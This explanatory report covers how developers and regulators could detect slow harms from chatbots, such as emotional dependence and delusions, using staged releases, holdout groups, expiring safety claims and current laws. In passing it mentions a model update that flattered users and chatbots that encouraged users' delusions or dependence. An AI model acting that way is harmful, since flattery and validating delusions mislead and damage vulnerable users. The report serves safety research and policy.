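Confirming a signal requires a comparison. By July 1999, American health officials had received 15 reports of bowel blockage in infants after they were given RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. Some unvaccinated infants have the same problem, so the reports alone could not prove that the vaccine was the cause. Officials recommended suspending the vaccine while investigators compared the vaccination dates of affected and healthy infants. The investigators found a much higher risk in the two weeks after the first dose, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

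Chatbots are harder to investigate because people use them continuously and the harm may take months to appear. A good report would therefore record the model version, when heavy use began, the hours of use per day and the date of the first symptom. It should also cover drug use, lost sleep, earlier illness and what happened when the person stopped using the chatbot.

### Separating the model's effect from other causes

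A developer can compare weekly rates for several months before and after a model change. A sudden jump in a stable rate suggests that the change may have caused it, but timing alone can mislead. Bergson and colleagues found that doctors had documented 24 of their 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. About 57% of the study period fell after that date, so a constant rate would have produced about 16 cases in that time. Growing chatbot use could account for much of the difference.

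Slow harms make such comparisons harder. If companies release models every month or two, analysts who accept any delay between release and harm can match almost every rise in harm to some release. They should decide in advance when the rise ought to begin, for example eight weeks after launch.

A staggered launch gives a better comparison because some regions get the model later. Suppose that psychiatric admissions rise from 100 to 130 a week in regions with the new model, and from 100 to 110 in regions that don't have it yet. Ten of the 30 extra admissions would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 20 that the model might explain. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is a safer assumption if the developer chooses the order at random and includes many regions.

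The amount and timing of use can also help show whether a chatbot causes harm. If it does, heavier use should usually bring more harm. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so analysts should examine conversation length separately from the number of weeks of use.

Heavy users differ from light users in many ways, so it helps to compare each person's weeks of heavy use with their other weeks. Researchers do something similar with vaccines by checking whether illnesses cluster in the days after a dose. In a hypothetical study of 200 people who have had a first psychotic episode, suppose heavy chatbot use covered 10% of all the weeks observed, both before and after the episodes began. If the timing were random, about 20 episodes would start in those weeks. If 60 did, the risk would be almost four times as high during heavy use as at other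 times.

This comparison controls for fixed differences such as genes or childhood, but early illness could still cause heavy use. Researchers can address this by studying changes unrelated to the user's state of mind, such as a long outage or the forced replacement of a model. If new episodes became rarer among heavy users after a replacement but not among light users, the old model would be a more likely cause.

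When a person improves after stopping a drug, that is another clue that the drug caused the harm. Drug-safety specialists call this a positive dechallenge. It is weak evidence that a chatbot caused psychosis, because patients who lose access to a chatbot in hospital also receive medication and sleep more. It is stronger when researchers decide at random who stops, as Zhao and colleagues did in their trial with ChatGPT users. A lack of improvement doesn't rule out the chatbot as the cause, since some harms, such as a lost friendship, may remain after the chats end.

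Linking chatbot accounts to health records, with users' consent, would be the most informative method. Researchers would then have dates and diagnoses even for people who never complained. If the normal risk is 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, detecting a doubling would take about 89,000 people per group for a year. Such a study could show whether the chatbot caused the episodes if it included a randomly chosen holdout group. Otherwise, it could still give an accurate rate, but researchers would have to allow for differences between the people who use each product.

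### Privacy and access for outsiders

The developer holds users' conversations, so outsiders mostly depend on what it chooses to publish. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to describe how often people use ChatGPT, for which tasks and in which regions. It is about the product's growth and does not examine users' wellbeing.

When a company monitors its users more closely, it also intrudes on them more. OpenAI sends potentially serious cases for deeper investigation and notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the few people who review these messages have fallen behind.

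Vecchione and colleagues found that people who confided in chatbots expected more privacy than the law guarantees. If users learn that strangers may read their messages, some will stop confiding. The measured rate of conversations in which users express suicidal thoughts would then fall, even though users were no safer.

Privacy protections can also remove the evidence most needed to study harm that develops over time. Anthropic's analysis tool gave Sharma and colleagues summaries of groups of conversations instead of users' raw messages. Privacy restrictions also limited them to analyzing conversations individually, so they could not see whether the same person kept returning with the same delusion.

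Akpinar and colleagues suggest analysing only the chatbot's replies, encrypting the results and never using them to judge individual users. This reduces the intrusion but doesn't end it, because the replies can repeat what users say. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, more than a third of the chatbot's messages restated what the user had said. A developer could go further by deleting the text after classification and keeping only a weekly count of risky replies for each user under a random code. A rise from two in the first week to 30 in the eighth would still be visible.

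OpenAI has tested "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. So far, they cover self-harm and harm to others, not emotional dependence or delusions as such.

Laura Reiley, Sophie Rottenberg's mother, has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to the chats of users who have died, according to Giacomazzo in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Those chats could show how the chatbot responded as their condition worsened. But to learn which replies were dangerous, researchers would also need the chats of similar users who survived.

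The law gives outsiders only partial access to company data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from online platforms and search engines the European Commission has designated as very large, so a chatbot is covered only if it falls within such a service. A California law signed in October 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to report, from July 2027, how often they refer users to crisis services. A high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the operator is good at detecting distress.

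Outside researchers could write the analysis and have the company run it, so that only totals leave its servers. An independent auditor would still have to check a sample of the labels. Some useful disclosures require no access to conversations. OpenAI could publish the precision and recall of its classifiers beside each weekly rate, along with the number of users who appear in more than one week.

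## Deciding whether to widen, hold or withdraw a release

Evidence about slow harms goes out of date even if the product stays the same, because users keep adding weeks of use. A developer that has followed people for 12 weeks knows very little about week 30. Before using a finding to decide on a release, it should write down which harm it measured, in which users, for how long, and how large an effect the study ruled out.

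### Safety claims that expire

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a developer has finished a 12-week stage with 100,000 people on each model, and its survey of 6,000 people per group found the dependency profile (wanting the AI more while liking it less) equally common, at 21%, on the new model and the old one. The developer might put this in its safety case:

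> In tests with more than 100,000 users, we found no evidence that the new model causes emotional dependence.

That may be true, but it is an unsound basis for a decision. A sounder claim would be:

> After 12 weeks, the share of adults with the dependency profile was at most 15 per 1,000 higher on the new model than on the old one (95% confidence, 6,000 surveyed in each group). We did not study under-18s or voice conversations. This claim lapses 12 weeks after launch, or sooner if we change the model's personality or memory, or if personal conversations become much more common.

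| | Unsound claim | Sound claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Emotional dependence", with no measure | A defined pattern in survey answers |
| Users | "More than 100,000", though only 12,000 answered | Adults using text, with the survey numbers |
| Period | Not stated | 12 weeks |
| Effect ruled out | None | More than 15 extra cases per 1,000 |
| End date | None | 12 weeks after launch, or when the model or its use changes |

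Reporting that up to 15 per 1,000 users could be harmed is less comforting than reporting "no evidence" of harm, because that rate would mean 7.5 million people among 500 million users. But it lets a manager argue about whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could truthfully report "no evidence" after surveying only 20 people.

The end date depends on how long the developer has observed people using the model. Twelve weeks after launch, the first public users will begin to exceed the length of use that the study covered. By then, the trial participants will be in week 24 if they have kept the new model. The developer could survey them and the comparison group in week 20, and extend the claim by eight weeks if the results are still good. This only works if the comparison group stays on the old model and the analysis takes less time than the trial participants' lead over the public.

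The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to justify in a report why a model's risks are acceptable, and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". Developers must update the report if one of those conditions occurs or if people start using the model in a materially different way. For their most capable models, they must also update it every six months unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and features have stayed the same.

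That exception makes sense for hacking, since an unchanged model is presumably about as good at hacking in month six as in month one. It makes less sense for dependence, because the users may have changed even if the model hasn't. New evidence of harm would still require an update, but a developer probably wouldn't find any unless it was following its users.

A developer should decide in advance what happens when a claim lapses. If nothing happens, the end date has no effect. Automatic withdrawal would be too drastic, because a lapsed claim is not evidence of harm. A reasonable default is to stop adding users and features until the developer has renewed the evidence.

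### Choosing when the evidence is partial

At the end of a stage, a developer has five main choices, and it can combine some of them.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | The stage ruled out harms large enough to matter, or a bigger stage would answer what is left | More people face whatever the stage missed |
| Hold | The result is unclear and more weeks or surveys could settle it | Everyone else waits for any improvement |
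| Restrict by age or feature | The harm is concentrated in one group or feature | Some people lose something they rely on |
| Change the model | A particular behaviour seems responsible | Much of the evidence no longer applies |
| Withdraw | The harm is severe, the model is a likely cause and no quick fix exists | Attached users may suffer, and the older model may be no safer |

Widening to the next stage is a much smaller step than launching to everyone. An unclear rise in loneliness after four weeks could justify a larger, 12-week stage, but hardly a launch to 500 million people. If the unclear result concerned suicide attempts, holding would be wiser, because the developer could not undo the harm.

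A hold is useful only if the developer keeps measuring, for example by surveying users again. The same people use the system for longer, so a hold can reveal slower harms without putting anyone new at risk.

To choose restrictions, a developer needs to know which users or features the harm involves. If it checks many groups or features, it may find an apparent problem in one of them by chance. It could test a suspect feature, such as memory, by turning it off for a random half of users and seeing whether they do better than the rest. Age limits need less proof, because children may be more vulnerable and the early stages of a release usually exclude them.

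Changing the model is often the best response to a specific fault, such as encouraging delusions. The developer can quickly check whether the fault is gone, but it has to restart the weeks of observation for harms that depend on the model's personality.

A release is easiest to withdraw in the first few days. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update that made its model flatter users within a week of releasing it, before many people could have grown attached to it. After a year, many more people may depend on a model.

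The people who make this decision should not be those who gain most from a launch. The EU code recommends that larger companies make at least one executive responsible for monitoring risk management, and that executive must not also run research or product development. Such an executive might have made some testers' doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update count for more.

### When withdrawal does harm

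OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested that they had lost a friend or companion, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. At ChatGPT's size, that could still be several hundred thousand people, probably including many of the users most attached to it.

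Restoring the model spared some people a sudden loss, but it also gave the keenest users six more months with the model that featured in most of the reported delusions. Nobody has shown whether the sudden loss or the longer access did more harm. OpenAI could have learned something about this in February by ending access in a random order over several weeks and surveying both the people who had lost the model and those who still had it. Everyone was going to lose access anyway, so the random order would have affected only when they lost it.

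*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest data on such losses. It covers 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed, restricted or ended an AI that people used for companionship. In 15 cases, the reasons included safety or compliance with rules, so steps meant to protect users are a common cause of these disruptions. Character.AI, for example, limited under-18s to two hours of conversation a day and then barred them from open-ended chats. Some users found losing access very distressing.

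For 19 of the cases, including the removal of GPT-4o, the researchers collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. Classifiers labelled each one for signs of distress. The researchers then estimated how far distress had jumped above its earlier trend, adjusting for changes in three other Reddit communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

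The table shows changes in odds. For example, if 2% of posts expressed suicidal thoughts, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The last two columns compare how large the jump was in different kinds of case.

| Expression in posts | Jump in an average case | Extra jump if the change cut off part of the relationship | Extra jump if users got no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
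| Anxiety | 10.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | 45.6% | No clear difference |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | No clear difference |
| Loneliness | No clear change | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| Depression | No clear change | 9.7% | 7.7% |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. The 95% range for the average jump in suicidal expression runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. The extra jump after a change that cut off part of the relationship is better supported, with a range from 10% to 91%.

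The study measures what people posted, and upset users may have posted more after a change while contented users stayed quiet. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time in earlier tests, but most of their flags for a rare sign could still be wrong. They might also mislabel someone who writes that a companion has "died". Except where users lost access completely, the researchers included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction, so the results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary update.

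The distress may also be brief. After the initial jump, stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend, which would cancel the jump in about two weeks. The researchers stopped at 14 days, so they could not see who recovered later or who moved to another chatbot.

These results are compatible with the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely. Those participants had volunteered, knew they would get their chatbots back and mostly used them for productivity. A break may help such people even though suddenly losing a companion chatbot may hurt someone who depends on it.

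A developer can make a withdrawal less painful by letting people export their conversations, keep the old model for a limited time or say goodbye. Warning them also seems to help. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people who knew that an AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly. But warning may not be enough. The companion app Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead but offered no practical help, and many of the 58 users in one study described the loss as a kind of death.

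More people may become attached to a model the longer it is available, so holding a doubtful one at an early stage is usually kinder than withdrawing it a year later.

### Who should have to prove what

Some people want developers to produce evidence on slow harms before a wide release, partly because these harms are hard to reverse and partly because of companies' incentives. Vecchione and colleagues argue that companies design chatbots to keep people engaged, while safety checks mostly examine single replies and crises and so miss reliance that deepens over weeks. If a company profits from the behaviour that may cause the harm, it seems fair to make it show that its product is safe. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, want China to add an advance risk assessment to its rules on humanlike AI, and to consider users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection.

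Others object that delay denies people something useful, and Vecchione and colleagues' own interviews support this. Many of their participants had turned to chatbots because they couldn't find or afford a therapist, and one could not pay $200 for help. The researchers also cite a figure showing that Americans waited an average of 48 days for behavioural health care in 2025.

People can keep using the old model while a new one is delayed, so the effect of waiting is the difference between the two. Suppose that the new model would save 500 million people five minutes a week each. With a 12-week delay, they would each miss out on saving an hour, or 500 million hours in total. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the new model would cause 20 more people per 1,000 to develop the dependency profile, or 10 million more people in total.

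A 12-week stage with 6,000 surveys in each group would have about a 75% chance of detecting a rise that large. On average, it would prevent about 750,000 cases, and users would lose roughly 670 hours of their time for each case prevented. If the chance of harm were only 1%, they would lose about 6,700 hours per case. These figures apply only if a full launch would do the harm before anyone could reverse it. They also count every case equally, though many might be mild. People can reasonably disagree about how many hours are worth losing to prevent a case, but whether the stage is worthwhile depends heavily on how strong the grounds are for suspecting harm.

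The old model may also be the more dangerous one, as GPT-4o appeared to be when Kirgis and colleagues compared it with GPT-5 on ChatGPT's website. Requiring months of evidence for every new model would have kept people on GPT-4o for longer.

Rare harms may take hundreds of thousands of users to detect, so opponents of delay are partly right when they also argue that only wide use reveals problems. But hundreds of thousands is a tiny fraction of a large chatbot's users, and a launch to everyone leaves no group without the release for comparison. Their argument is therefore a better reason for a large stage with a holdout group than for an immediate full launch.

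How much evidence a developer needs before widening a release should depend on what has changed. If the developer makes a chatbot warmer, gives it memory or offers it to children, it has good reason to suspect slow harms and should gather evidence over weeks before a wide release. If it makes the same model faster, a normal launch with a holdout group is probably enough. It should release a fix for a known danger quickly and follow up afterwards.

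### What the rules require in late 2026

None of the main rules on these harms requires a developer to follow a group of users for a set number of weeks or to keep a comparison group. The EU's and China's rules come closest because they call for some checks after release.

| Rules | Status | Main duties that bear on slow harms | Evidence over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | Monitor effects and report serious incidents | Partly |
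| California companion chatbot law | Binding | Follow a suicide protocol and report crisis referrals from July 2027 | No, only safeguards and reports |
| New York companion law | Binding | Follow a suicide protocol and remind users that they are talking to an AI | No, only safeguards |
| China's measures on humanlike AI | Binding | Don't induce dependence; assess the service at launch and as it grows | Partly |
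| US accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |

#### The European Union

The relevant EU duties cover only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Companies can follow the code of practice to show compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code goes far beyond current industry practice. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, including by ordering recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

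Under the code, developers must monitor a model's effects after release and go ahead only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The code suggests expanding access gradually, based on monitoring, and supporting outside research on a model's effects. These are only examples, so developers can choose other methods.

Every developer that signs the code must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Emotional dependence isn't on that list, so a company has to monitor it only if the company itself identifies it as a systemic risk.

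If a model contributes to serious harm to someone's mental health, the developer must report it within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, or within 10 days if someone died. The reports must include dates and the chain of events, which could help investigators estimate how long harms take to develop. They can't show how common a harm is, and a company that doesn't check how its users are doing may have little to report. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the EU AI Act's separate reporting duty under Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, which most general chatbots are not.

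#### California and New York

Both state laws, as enacted in 2025, require companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are under 18. 辛 (2026) compares American and Chinese policy in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and describes the American approach as leaving people to decide how close to get to an AI, with legal intervention only for extremes such as suicide and self-harm.

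An operator could follow either law perfectly while its users became dependent. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night would never see a reminder that appears after three hours. California's yearly reports will include the number of referrals to crisis services, but they won't show whether users became lonelier.

#### China

China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that simulate a human personality for continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and question-answering tools that don't involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers may not cater excessively to users in ways that induce dependence and damage their real relationships. They also may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18.

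Providers must carry out a safety assessment before launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The later assessments could provide evidence about longer use, because some people may have used the service for months by then. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, shows that an assessment must cover the number of users, their ages and hours of use, complaints, and how emergencies are handled. But providers do not have to compare users with anyone else or find out whether users' friendships have suffered.

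A provider that finds a serious safety risk must act, for example by restricting features or suspending the service. It must also tell users before it ends a service, or publish a notice promptly if it can't warn them. That would give attached users some protection, though the provider doesn't have to offer them other help. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, even when someone's health has suffered, so a large company would worry more about an order to stop the service.

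#### The US accord

Under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set up internal controls, check them, hire independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls cover capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and models that break into other systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

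A company could choose to treat sycophancy as an alignment problem and monitor it under the accord. But the auditors assess whether a company's controls work, so a company with no control for emotional dependence could pass the audit without anyone asking how its users are doing after three months.
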